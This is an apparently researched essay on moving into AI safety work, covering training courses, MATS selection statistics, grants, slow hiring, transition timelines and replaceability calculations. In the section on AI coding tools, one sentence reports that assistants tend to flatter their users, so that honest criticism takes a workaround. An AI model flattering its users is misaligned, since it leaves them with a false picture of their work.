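| 4 | A one-week research project with a mentor |

ARENA participants spend most days programming in pairs. At 40 hours a week, the full course takes about 200 hours, less than half the low estimate for an engineer in the 2022 guide. ARENA can be faster because it admits only people who already have some of the skills, and because a teaching assistant can solve in minutes a problem that might delay someone studying alone by a day.

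Applications for the ninth round closed twelve weeks before it began, so a person in a hurry may do better to start alone. The exercises are free online, and there is a chat group for people studying independently. A programme in several Asian and Australasian cities teaches the same material over fourteen weeks, with Saturday classes so that participants can keep their jobs.

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* is for people who can already code and want something to show employers. They spend 25 hours extending a paper or improving research software, with a weekly check-in, and publish a write-up. Some past participants have reproduced findings from METR. A project this small is unlikely to produce important findings, but it gives participants early experience of research.

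### What AI coding tools change

In 2022, people learning to do AI research had to write most of their code themselves. By May 2026, Todd described AI as very good at software tasks that take several hours, though still far from able to do most jobs. A newcomer can now ask an AI assistant to write training code, explain an error message or criticise her summary of a paper. Assistants tend to flatter their users, so she may get more honest criticism if she says someone else wrote the summary. In 2025, one researcher who supervises trainees noticed that they had become much better within six months, and attributed a good part of the improvement to better AI tools.

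The 2022 estimates are therefore probably too high for work that is mainly writing code. They may be about right for learning to choose an experiment and to notice when its result is wrong. Suppose an assistant writes a test on which a model scores 95 per cent, but accidentally includes the answers in the questions. A beginner might publish the score, while an experienced researcher would be suspicious of it and look for the cause.

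AI tools also make published code weaker evidence of ability, because an employer can't easily tell whether the applicant wrote it. A newcomer can give better evidence by explaining why she chose an experiment, what she expected and what went wrong. She still has to practise programming without AI, because some fellowships and employers ban it in their coding tests. AI tools may also reduce the number of junior posts by the time she finishes.

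### Fellowships and degrees

Several advisers recommend that people who can get a fellowship choose it over a degree. Fellows work on a safety problem from the start, with a mentor who knows what other researchers need, while students may have to spend months on courses that have little to do with AI safety. A fellowship can also lead to an academic publication. *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted half the papers from the thirteen-week programme's spring 2025 group.

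A one-year master's takes about nine months longer than such a fellowship. To compensate, the degree has to make each later year of work 19 per cent more valuable if the median time to the deadline is three years, or 68 per cent more valuable if it is one year. A 19 per cent improvement is quite possible for someone with no background in machine learning, especially if the degree includes research.

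Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes how Alexandra Souly retrained for AI safety. She was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change fields. The foundation helped pay for a master's in machine learning at University College London, where she worked with doctoral students on research. During a later internship at Berkeley, she co-wrote a widely used test of how easily people can get around a model's safeguards. She then joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

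Fellowships reject most applicants, so many people don't have a choice between a fellowship and a degree. Some employers still want a degree for their most competitive posts. Someone offered a place on a good degree course but no fellowship should compare the degree with a year of independent study or relevant work.

### Policy, operations and communications

Todd says it is "very possible" to get into operations, communications or policy in a couple of months without a background in AI. The best support for this is a survey he and a colleague did of 38 people who run AI safety organisations. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, published in September 2025, reports that several of them would hire someone, except for technical research, who had learned about AI safety through a BlueDot course or a fellowship and was either talented or had one to three years of relevant experience.

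When asked how people should prepare, the leaders most often named BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship (on European AI policy) and MATS. Fewer named the fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London. Several also suggested working at a start-up to gain operations or engineering experience and get used to moving fast.

They found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. A Mandarin speaker can learn enough about AI safety in a short course to be useful, but an AI researcher can't learn Mandarin that quickly. So people who already have one of these scarce qualities have the most to gain from a few weeks of study.

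The survey has obvious weaknesses. 80,000 Hours chose the organisations, and its summary doesn't give the number of leaders behind each answer, so "several" could mean four or twenty. It also records what employers say they want, which may differ from what they select for when choosing among many applicants.

For a policy job, a newcomer needs to learn the arguments about AI, how legislation works and who influences it. She can practise by summarising a bill or answering a government consultation, and show the result to employers. The leaders thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty. Someone with none may need an intermediate job, because she can't build working relationships with officials by reading.

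Operations staff and communications specialists usually bring their main skill from earlier jobs. Renn, who leads communications at SaferAI, had spent over ten years handling crisis communications at the United Nations and the Red Cross, according to 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*. Such a move can be very quick. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* quotes someone who got a job at SaferAI within a few weeks of an introduction by one of the charity's advisers.

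Other people have found it much slower. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes treating her paid web design work as a side project for six months. She redesigned websites for two AI safety groups as a volunteer, took a short BlueDot course and went to a conference, where people assured her that the field needed her skills. By June she had some promising leads but no paid contract. One commenter pointed out that if the demand for people like her were huge, they would not have to work unpaid for months to get a job.

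Jim Chapman, an urban planning consultant with thirty years of experience, started looking for work on AI and other threats to humanity at 57. His *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* reports that by the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and meetings with some 140 people, which is more than four months of full-time work. *Update From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* reports that he found a role after 27 more applications in early 2025. Stories like his show that a long career doesn't guarantee a fast move, but they can't show how long a typical move takes.

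The surveyed leaders strongly advised newcomers to publish their work, including blog posts and videos. Marais doubts that this is a good use of time for most people outside research and communications. Ben West, who hires generalists, agreed in a reply. He would rather see candidates "clearly demonstrate success" in the work they want to do, which usually doesn't involve writing. On this view, an accountant would do better to sort out a small charity's books and ask for a reference than to write an essay about AI risk. The two recommendations are compatible if the aim is to let an employer check a person's ability, since a researcher's best proof is often a piece of writing.

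### Twelve weeks for a software engineer

Suppose an engineer programs well in Python but has never trained a neural network. She can study 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, a total of 480 hours. The illustrative schedule below draws on the courses and exercises already described and ends each stage with a test.

| Weeks | Work | Hours | Test before continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *AGI Strategy*, further reading | 40 | She can discuss the main risks for half an hour with someone in the field |
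| 2 | *Technical AI Safety*, conversations with researchers | 40 | She can name a research problem she wants to work on and explain why it matters |
| 3–4 | Machine-learning basics, a small transformer | 80 | Without AI help, she can find mistakes that a friend has put into her code |
| 5–6 | ARENA exercises on evaluations | 80 | She can build a small evaluation and explain the model's score |
| 7–9 | Replicating one modest paper | 120 | She gets the main result, or can explain why she doesn't |
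| 10–11 | A small experiment that extends the paper | 80 | A researcher she doesn't know well finds it worth detailed comments |
| 12 | Write-up and applications | 40 | She has a public result and can defend it in an interview |

She can do the first two weeks during her annual holiday, so if no research problem interests her by then, she can go back to work without having resigned. If she fails the test after week 4, she will have spent 160 hours instead of 480. She might repeat that stage once, since some people only need more practice, and then consider an engineering or operations job that involves less research. She could also return to her old job and donate.

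The three weeks for replication are the tightest part of the plan. They allow 120 hours for something DeepMind once expected to take a good candidate a few hundred hours. AI tools should help, but she also needs to choose a paper with a small model and published code. If the replication takes five weeks, it would be better to write it up well than to rush an original experiment.

She shouldn't leave all her applications until week 12. Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow* advertised a programme starting on 9 February 2026 with a deadline ten weeks earlier, so if she waits until she has finished studying, she could easily lose another three months before a fellowship begins. She could apply around week 6 with a transformer and an evaluation to show, then send employers her later work as she finishes it. In week 2 she should also ask people at organisations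 she likes what would most improve her chances of being hired in three months, and change the schedule if they all agree.

### Paying for the transition

An engineer who leaves her job for twelve weeks loses almost a quarter of her annual salary, and may need to cover several more months while she looks for work. BlueDot's Rapid Grants provide up to $20,000 for a project or a period of study, including living costs, and decisions take about five days on average. BlueDot has awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 of these grants, or about $3,200 each. A grant of that size would pay for a conference or some computing time but wouldn't replace a salary for long.

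For a full-time move, BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000, with a decision in about two weeks. The 84 grants so far average about $63,000. Applicants must show that they have already taken concrete steps, explain how their plan could reduce catastrophic risks from AI or biological threats, and set milestones. Recipients can't keep even a part-time job during the grant, and they return unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's or a doctorate, because it doesn't consider them the most direct route for most people. It also can't send money to some countries, including India and China. BlueDot's *Grants* states that applicants don't need to have taken one of its courses.

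Coefficient Giving has a wider scheme that covers both degrees and independent study, and accepts applicants from any country. It aims to review proposals within six weeks. It would consider, for example, a software engineer who needs three months to earn information-security certificates, or a physics graduate who wants six months to learn machine learning. One past recipient, Robi Rahman, had earned to give for three years before he decided to work on AI directly. Coefficient Giving paid for four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's in data science, and he later worked for the research group Epoch AI.

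Another recipient, Bryce Cai, got a grant for three to six months and planned to study interpretability and AI control. He changed his plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, which led to a full-time job testing AI models. He estimates that without the grant he would have made the move several months later. The foundation selected these examples itself, so they show what a grant can do when things go well.

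Some training programmes pay participants. Pivotal's nine-week fellowship in early 2026 paid £6,000 to £8,000 and provided meals and support for travel and housing. LASR offered £11,000 for thirteen weeks, plus food and travel. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, accommodation and meals, so participants still need savings for rent or a mortgage at home.

Someone with enough savings may prefer not to apply for a grant. Coefficient Giving prioritizes people who couldn't otherwise find enough money, and BlueDot asks what its funding would change. If an engineer can live on $15,000 of her own money for three months, a funder can spend that sum on someone who couldn't leave their job without it.

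## From training to a paid post

After twelve weeks of study, the engineer still needs someone to take her on. People who want to do research often try to enter the field through a fellowship such as MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security). Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London, with mentors from organisations including Anthropic and Redwood Research. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme's largest round up to that point, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

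*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May, gives detailed figures on who got in. It names no author or publisher, and it isn't on MATS's website. Whoever wrote it had MATS's internal records and was making recommendations for the next round, so it is probably a working document by someone at MATS or working for it, but nothing confirms this. The text contradicts the tables beside it in several places, and it is safer to rely on the tables.

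### Who got into MATS in summer 2026

The table follows the applicants through the selection, using the figures in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or similar attention | 519 | 23.6% |
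| Appeared on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people on the mentors' lists went on a waiting list. Applicants interested in experiments on AI models had the highest offer rate, at 6.4 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for those interested in policy and strategy. Many people ticked several fields, so these rates don't show how someone who applied only for policy would have fared.

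The biggest cut came before any mentor had looked at an application. A language model first removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It then graded the rest against written criteria, and for experimental research, by far the most popular field, the grades went into a formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical grade, other software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the work she is applying for, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it is in a distant one.

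Suppose an engineer gets 4 for software, 2 for mathematics, 1 for machine learning, 3 for soft skills and 2 for some research in a remote field, on a scale from 0 to 4. Her score is 1.8. After some months of study and a replication project, her grades for machine learning and research both rise to 3, and the graders consider her research a neighbouring area. Her score is now 2.8. Two-thirds of the increase comes from research, so a completed project may help her more than another course. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average score of 1.78 among people this stage eliminated and 2.46 among those who went on to the mentors. Nobody knows how often twelve weeks of work raises someone's grades that much.

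*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows that, among applicants for experimental research, mentors ranked 28.7 per cent of the top-scoring fifth but only 0.9 per cent of the bottom fifth. This gap makes the score look more accurate than it is, because mentors rarely reviewed low scorers. Among applicants whom mentors did review, a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides most of these reviewed applicants into tenths by score, and mentors ranked 19 per cent of the lowest tenth and 38 per cent of the highest.

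Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, selects his own fellows through a separate process. Of the fourteen people he had already trained who fell short on the MATS score, eight still made a ranked list, mostly through his process. None of the 892 others who fell short and had no special route made one. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast suggests that applicants benefit greatly when a mentor has already seen them work.

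### Applying a second time

About a quarter of the applicants, 569 people, had applied to MATS before. Mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of them and 6.2 per cent of first-timers, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Much of the difference arose at the scoring stage. Among applicants for experimental research who reached the mentors, mentors ranked 25.9 per cent of returning applicants and 14.6 per cent of first-timers. The rate for returning applicants was almost 1.8 times as high, although the accompanying text says that mentors hardly distinguished between the two groups.

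Repeat applicants may have learned more about AI safety in the meantime, or known how to fill in the form. People who came close the first time were probably also more willing to try again, while people with no chance gave up. The form recorded only whether someone had applied before, not when or how far they got, so the data can't separate these explanations. They therefore don't show that reapplying would more than double a rejected applicant's chances. But if she has since finished a good project, the first rejection is a poor reason not to reapply.

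Competition has grown. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the sixth MATS cohort, 878 for the seventh, then 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 (including seven duplicates) for the summer of 2026. Between the sixth and ninth cohorts, the share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20 to 28 per cent, and the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 per cent. The text beside these figures describes the opposite trend, probably because the summer 2026 column shows a sudden drop in doctorates. But that column adds up to only 75 per cent, so a lot of data must be missing.

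### What predicts a good fellow

Mentors rate their fellows on skill in the field, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well application features predicted these ratings in three earlier cohorts. Together, the features explained 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in the first cohort, 34 per cent in the second and 26 per cent in the third. Each calculation used only 55 to 67 fellows, so a formula with several features will fit partly by chance. No single feature strongly predicted the ratings in all three cohorts.

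A coding test was especially disappointing. People with high marks were more likely to get in, but among those who got in, marks had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Coding ability could still matter, because a fellow who got in despite a low mark probably had some other strength. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball, but taller professionals aren't always better players, because the short ones who made it are exceptional in other ways. The test may still be good at excluding people who can't program, even if it is little help in predicting which of two good programmers will become the better researcher.

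One rejection is therefore weak evidence about a newcomer's ability. According to the analysis, selectors can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but ranking those in the top fifth is largely guesswork.

### Where MATS alumni go

When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it said about 80 per cent of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. The notice for the autumn round gives the same figure, but only for alumni who graduated before 2025. That leaves out recent fellows, many of whom may still be looking for work. MATS also reports a total of 527 alumni in the autumn notice, but doesn't explain how it traced them or how many it failed to reach.

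The surveys of alumni are less conclusive than the headline figure suggests. In one 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems behave as intended. But only 72 alumni replied, a response rate of 46 per cent, so the figure represents 56 people out of about 157. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. It is probably below 78 per cent, because alumni who returned to their old careers have less reason to answer a survey about careers in AI safety.

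A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents from all eight cohorts up to then. MATS counted 446 fellows a few months later, so roughly a quarter may have replied. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper limit. Its employment figures are also inconsistent. The text gives the share working for AI safety organisations as 50 to 80 per cent or more, but the table, which covers 106 people, shows 83 to 100 per cent in every cohort. For one cohort, the table puts all 15 respondents at safety organisations and 87 per cent of them at leading AI companies. Either the two categories overlap or the coding contains a mistake.

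The survey is more useful on how MATS helped. Respondents most often named better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30), followed by professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). So by the alumni's own account, MATS helped partly by making their abilities visible to employers.

Even if every fellow answered a survey, it couldn't show how much MATS had changed their careers. MATS admits people who are already promising, and some would have found work in AI safety without it. Comparing fellows with all 2,203 applicants would be unfair for the same reason. It would be better to compare them with applicants who only just missed a place. Mentors thought the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list good enough to rank, so researchers could compare them a few years later with the 63 fellows who came closest to missing out. If 70 per cent of those fellows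 and 60 per cent of the waiting list then worked in AI safety, a rough estimate of MATS's effect would be the difference, ten percentage points.

But with only 63 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about 17 points, so the comparison would need several cohorts. Some people on the waiting list would get a place, reapply successfully or join another fellowship, which would make MATS look less useful than it is. The researchers would also have to trace the people MATS turned away as carefully as those it accepted.

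### ARENA and Astra

The ARENA course in London received 571 applications for the round that ended on 26 June 2026, and 26 people completed it. ARENA reports that on the last day, six of them had a full-time post in AI safety due to start within four months, but all six had secured it before the course began. Six more were in a hiring process, two of them as a direct result of attending. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one intended to work in a related field.

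So nobody had gained a full-time post through the course by the time it finished. Eight of the participants had come from AI safety work or another fellowship. In the previous round, which ended in February, ARENA had about 370 applicants and 29 participants. At the end, four were in a hiring process, 24 were applying or planning to, and one already worked on alignment part-time. A survey on the last day is much too early to judge a five-week course.

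The research centre Constellation reports a much better figure for its six-month Astra Fellowship. In its call for the *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, it says that over 80 per cent of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. This too is the organiser's own count of people it chose. It now seeks applicants with some experience, such as MATS alumni or mid-career professionals who have already done a fellowship. All three programmes may count someone who does ARENA, then MATS, then Astra as a success, although the field has gained only one person.

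### The odds over several applications

At 5.7 per cent each, five independent applications give a 25 per cent chance of at least one offer:

1 − (1 − 0.057)^5 = 0.25

Twelve applications would give about a 50 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. However, this calculation assumes the outcomes are independent, and the same person is applying each time with the same CV. If one programme rejects her because she has never done research, the next will probably reject her for the same reason.

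The MATS scores show roughly how much this matters. About two-thirds of the people on mentors' lists got an offer, so each group's chance of an offer is roughly two-thirds of its chance of making a list. The last column assumes that four other programmes select people as MATS does, and that within each group, results at different programmes are independent.

| Score at MATS | One application | At least one offer from five |
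|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.6% | 3% |
| Second fifth | 1.8% | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 2% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.6% | 25% |
| Top fifth | 19% | 65% |
| Average | 5.8% | 22% |

The average is a little below 25 per cent, but few applicants are close to it. A strong applicant can be fairly confident of getting in somewhere, while someone in the lowest fifth could apply to every programme for years without success. The real differences between applicants may be even larger, because the score leaves out much of what mentors look for.

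Rejections are also evidence of an applicant's chances. If she doesn't know which fifth of applicants she belongs to, five rejections lower the chance that she is in the top fifth from 20 to 9 per cent, and the chance that her sixth application succeeds from 5.8 to 3.8 per cent. The stage she reached is much better evidence. Of the summer applicants who reached the mentors, 16 per cent received an offer, and of those who reached a work test, an interview or similar attention, 24 per cent did. Someone who has had three interviews and no offer should keep applying, whereas someone who has failed five times at the first stage needs to change her application or the skills and experience behind it.

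### 670 applications for one post

Experienced professionals face a different obstacle, since few of them want a research fellowship. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 people who were trying to move into AI safety from fields such as law, government, operations and technology, and to seven who lead organisations in the field or recruit for it. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen described the move as the most complicated career change they had made.

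One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Yet posts stayed unfilled for months. One senior candidate went through an eight-stage, eight-month process for a job managing a small team. It included several interviews with leaders, a work trial and two tests totalling eight hours. It is odd that organisations take so long if they have so many applicants and believe that time is short.

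Good candidates may really be scarce. Recruiters described CVs tailored so closely to the advertisement that they couldn't be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. At one organisation, candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A large pile of applications can therefore contain few suitable people, and finding them takes time. Reading 670 applications takes about 56 hours at five minutes each. One interviewee reported spending 30 seconds on each, which would reduce the total to under six hours, but a recruiter reading that quickly will miss anyone whose strengths aren't obvious.

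A shortage of qualified candidates can't be the only explanation, though. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified enough to advance immediately. MATS mentors likewise ranked 50% more people than received offers.

Several of the professionals blamed employers' caution. Some employers told them that they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. That can be sensible in a small team, where a bad hire takes up the time of the people who have to supervise and eventually dismiss him. But waiting does more harm when the deadline is closer. If the median time to the deadline is three years, an employer who leaves a post empty for eight months needs a person who is 17 per cent better to make up for the delay. If the median is one year, he needs someone 59 per cent better. People may well differ that much, but waiting is worthwhile only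 if the employer can tell them apart. The MATS ratings suggest that this is hard to do from an application, although an employer should learn more from a long work trial. A commenter who had worked in finance wrote that employers there accept the occasional bad hire as a normal part of business and worry more about posts left open.

The remaining explanation is that employers and outsiders don't understand each other's signals. Five people on the hiring side described questions about an applicant's values that in practice tested whether she had attended the right events, done the right programmes and learned the vocabulary. Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere. Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals counted. One, with ten years in product development, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell him what.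 A public health worker wrote in a comment that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although her work had mostly involved making decisions under great uncertainty.

MATS data show a similar pattern. A reference from an AI safety organisation was the most useful kind for an applicant, and the formula counts research in a remote field at only 60 per cent of its value. These preferences may have reasons other than prejudice. A safety researcher's reference may carry more information because the selectors know what she means by "excellent". A biologist's experience does transfer less directly to work on language models, but judging an accountant by the conferences she has attended is harder to defend.

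The interviews don't show which explanation matters most. Most of the professionals volunteered after an earlier article about hiring in the field, which probably attracted people with a grievance, and the interviewers did not separate people who had found work from those still looking. MATS's own interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 support part of each explanation. MATS concluded that "hyper-selective hiring" was keeping promising people out, while AI was raising the standard for humans. Scarce ability probably explains a good deal for research posts, since few people have done similar work before. For operations, law and communications, where thousands of people already have the main skill, slow hiring and unfamiliar signals are more convincing explanations.

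An outsider can improve the signals by getting a reference from someone the next employer knows. Before a long hiring process starts, she can also ask how many stages it has, how soon the employer will decide and whether she will get feedback. Seven interviewees complained that they had received little or no feedback, so they could not tell whether they lacked skill or the timing was bad.

Organisations could also share the work of assessing applicants. One interviewee recommended copying the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States, in which graduates took a single test that every federal agency recognised and the successful ones worked in government for two years. AI safety has no common employer to run such a scheme, but a few organisations that hire for similar posts could agree on one work test. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend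 2,000 hours in total, and a shared test could help fill several posts in the same time.

### How long the whole route takes

Fellowships add waiting time because applications close months before the program starts. Applications for the MATS round that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 closed on 6 September, four and a half months before the start. Someone who decides to retrain in December 2026 has missed that round. If MATS follows last year's calendar, she can apply in mid-January for a fellowship that runs from June to August. ARENA is shorter but takes almost four months from its application deadline to its last day.

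The table adds up the months in three illustrative cases. The accountant already has the skills for an operations job and needs only a short course. One engineer studies full-time and gets into a fellowship on her first attempt, while the other studies in the evenings and has to apply twice. The months for hiring and learning the job are guesses, since one person found work within weeks of an introduction and another spent eight months in a single hiring process.

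| Stage | Accountant | Engineer, full-time study | Engineer, evening study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study before the first application | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Waiting for the fellowship to start | – | 4 | 4 |
| Extra wait after a rejection | – | – | 4 |
| Fellowship | – | 3 | 3 |
| Finding a job | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Learning the job | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 27 |
| Value left, three-year median | 91% | 75% | 59% |
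| Value left, one-year median | 75% | 42% | 21% |

The claim that people can move into the field within three months could therefore be true for someone like the accountant if hiring goes quickly, but it is very unlikely to be true for anyone who needs a fellowship first.

For research, the totals may be too pessimistic, because a fellow can do useful work before she has a permanent job. The full-time engineer finishes her fellowship after nine months. MATS then offers paid extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it has accepted roughly 80 per cent of the fellows who applied. If her research is already useful when the fellowship ends, she keeps 84 per cent of its value instead of 75 per cent, assuming a three-year median.

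Publications take longer. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that 12 of 87 fellows in the ninth MATS cohort had published something within about six months after the programme, compared with 26 of 42 in the sixth cohort within about two years. A researcher can be useful without publishing, for example by testing a model before its release, but a fellow whose impact depends on other researchers reading her paper should allow for this delay.

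These totals apply only to people who succeed, and the risk of failure can reduce expected value more than delay does. With a three-year median, a lag of fifteen months removes a quarter of the value of an engineer's work. If she also has a one-in-two chance of ever finding a post, the expected value falls to 37 per cent of the original. She can't work out that chance from the figures MATS, ARENA and Constellation publish, because they cover only the people those programmes admitted.

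Seven of the professionals in the 2026 interviews had reached a point where they felt unable to continue. Five had started their own ventures, such as a consultancy. These may turn into useful work, but they may also leave many small projects that no one has the money to expand. An engineer can limit the loss by deciding in advance how much she will put into the attempt. She might apply for fellowships in two rounds, which take about eight months from the first application to the second result, and try a third only if one of the first two led to an interview.

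## The difference one more worker makes

An engineer who finds a position still has to ask how much of her work would have happened without her. Many people answer that AI safety lacks talent, so talented people should retrain. Effective altruists have heard a similar argument before. *The career and the community* (2019) says that people who went into earning to give had understood that good projects lacked money, and that the next message was that direct work lacked talent. It calls this "a very misleading phrase", because many talented people, particularly recent graduates without job skills, then failed to find positions and became disillusioned.

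### What the field is short of

The argument has four premises:

1. Useful work is going undone.
2. It is going undone for lack of people.
3. Retraining would make the engineer one of the people it lacks.
4. She would achieve more than whoever would otherwise get the post.

The first is easy to accept, since METR's staff had about thirty promising projects but could take on only one or two. The second and third are harder to defend, because "a lack of talent" can mean several things.

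| What is scarce | What an employer notices | What one more trained newcomer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Few people apply | Nearly all of her work |
| Excellent applicants | Many people apply, but the post stays empty | A lot if she is excellent, otherwise little |
| Managers and mentors | Good people apply, but nobody has time to supervise them | Little, and she may slow down a senior colleague |
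| Organisations able to hire | Good people apply, but there are too few posts | Little, unless she helps to create posts |

An organisation that receives 670 applications for one post has plenty of applicants. For technical research, the best-supported shortage is of mentors. Hiring managers and research leads told MATS in late 2025 that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even if there is money to hire more. They therefore hire people who need hardly any supervision. This would explain why some posts stay empty while promising applicants can't find jobs.

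In a survey of mentors in the winter of 2023–24, MATS found that for 95 per cent of them, taking on one more fellow would have meant less progress on their own projects. Suppose an hour of a mentor's research is worth five hours of a newcomer's. If he spends four hours a week supervising her, the research he gives up is worth half of her 40-hour week. If he spends eight, it is worth the whole week, and she adds nothing on balance until she becomes more independent. Mentors accept this partly because they expect newcomers to contribute more later, but a near deadline leaves less time for that.

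The shortage of organisations is harder to measure. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme its author helped build, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. If both rates continued for three years, there would be three times as many applicants as now for each person who finds work. Applications from would-be mentors grow even faster, at 2.2-fold a year, which is odd if mentors are the main shortage, though perhaps many of them lack the experience to supervise well. The author concludes that the main shortages are of training programmes and founders, but admits to offering "a lot of hot takes" and to having founded such an organisation.

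Whether excellent applicants are scarce depends on what "excellent" means. MATS wrote after its winter 2023–24 round that the applicants it only just rejected were generally quite talented. But a critic in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* says that half the fellows at the end of a recent round could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Both could be right if programmes find plenty of people who are good at machine learning but fewer who understand the risks from AI.

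The talent argument is therefore weak for a junior researcher who needs close supervision, but much stronger for someone who can work alone, manage others or set up an organisation.

### A worker who is 20 per cent better

The fourth premise is about replaceability. Suppose the engineer takes a post that would otherwise have gone to a runner-up, whose work there would have been worth 100 a year. If her work is worth 120, she adds only 20 a year in that post. Her total impact also depends on what the runner-up does instead.

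| Without her | With her | What she adds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The runner-up takes the post | He leaves the field | 20 |
| The runner-up takes the post | He does safety work worth 70 elsewhere, in a post that would have been empty | 90 |
| The post stays empty | He is not involved | 120 |

The runner-up might instead take a post from a third person. Suppose there are three equally important posts, filled by people whose work is worth 100, 80 and 60, for a total of 240. If the engineer, whose work is worth 120, joins and employers choose the best three, the total rises to 120 + 100 + 80 = 300. She adds 60, the difference between her work and that of the person left without a post, so she would add more if that person's work were worth less.

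A formula covers all these cases:

value added = h − p × (r − e) − y

Here h is the value of her work in the post, r is the value the runner-up's work would have had, p is the chance that the employer would otherwise have hired him, and e is the value he adds elsewhere if she gets the post. The last term, y, is what she would have achieved without the post. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* also subtracts this value, but from the employer's point of view, because hiring an altruist does less good if she would have done nearly as much elsewhere. If p is a half, e is 30 and her donations would have paid for work worth 50, the engineer adds 120 − 35 − 50 = 35.

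She may not really be 20 per cent better, because employers choose by interviews and work tests, whose results depend partly on luck. If only half of the gap they measure is real, she is 10 per cent better and adds 10 fewer points in every row of the table. In the first row, that halves her contribution. The MATS data on how poorly selectors rank good applicants suggest that the real gap is often small.

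### When the runner-up matters less

80,000 Hours once relied heavily on the replaceability argument, and later apologised for presenting it too simply. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the charity admitted it had sometimes suggested that a job's direct impact was typically near zero, and worried that this had discouraged people from joining high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. The argument shows only that a worker's true impact is smaller than it appears, and it can still be large even if it is half as large as it appears.

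The employer may have no acceptable second choice, or may prefer an empty post to a risky hire. More commonly, the employer would have found someone later. Suppose that without the engineer, the employer would have needed another eight months to hire the runner-up. Over two years, the engineer's work is worth 240 and the runner-up's sixteen months would have been worth 133, so the engineer adds 107. If the runner-up could have started at once, the engineer would add only 40. Over ten years, the eight-month delay makes proportionally much less difference, since the engineer adds 267 with it and 200 without it. Filling a vacancy early is therefore a larger part of a worker's contribution when the deadline is close.

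The number of jobs may not be fixed either. *Replaceability arguments are overblown* points out that many firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, hire everyone who is good enough, so someone who joins doesn't take anyone else's place. A safety organisation with money and spare managers could do the same, but few have spare managers. Some larger ones do, but can't expand because internal rules limit their headcount.

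A worker can also make a difference by doing things in a job that nobody else would have thought of. According to *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a programmer has no counterfactual impact if an equally good person could have replaced her, but she does have an impact if she automates her colleagues' work and the other candidates would not have taken the initiative to do so.

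Finally, a person who founds an organisation creates jobs instead of competing for one. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 489 full-time staff at 45 non-technical AI safety organisations, or about 11 each. A founder who builds an organisation of that size adds ten people to the field besides herself if all her hires come from outside it, but only five if half of them come from other safety groups.

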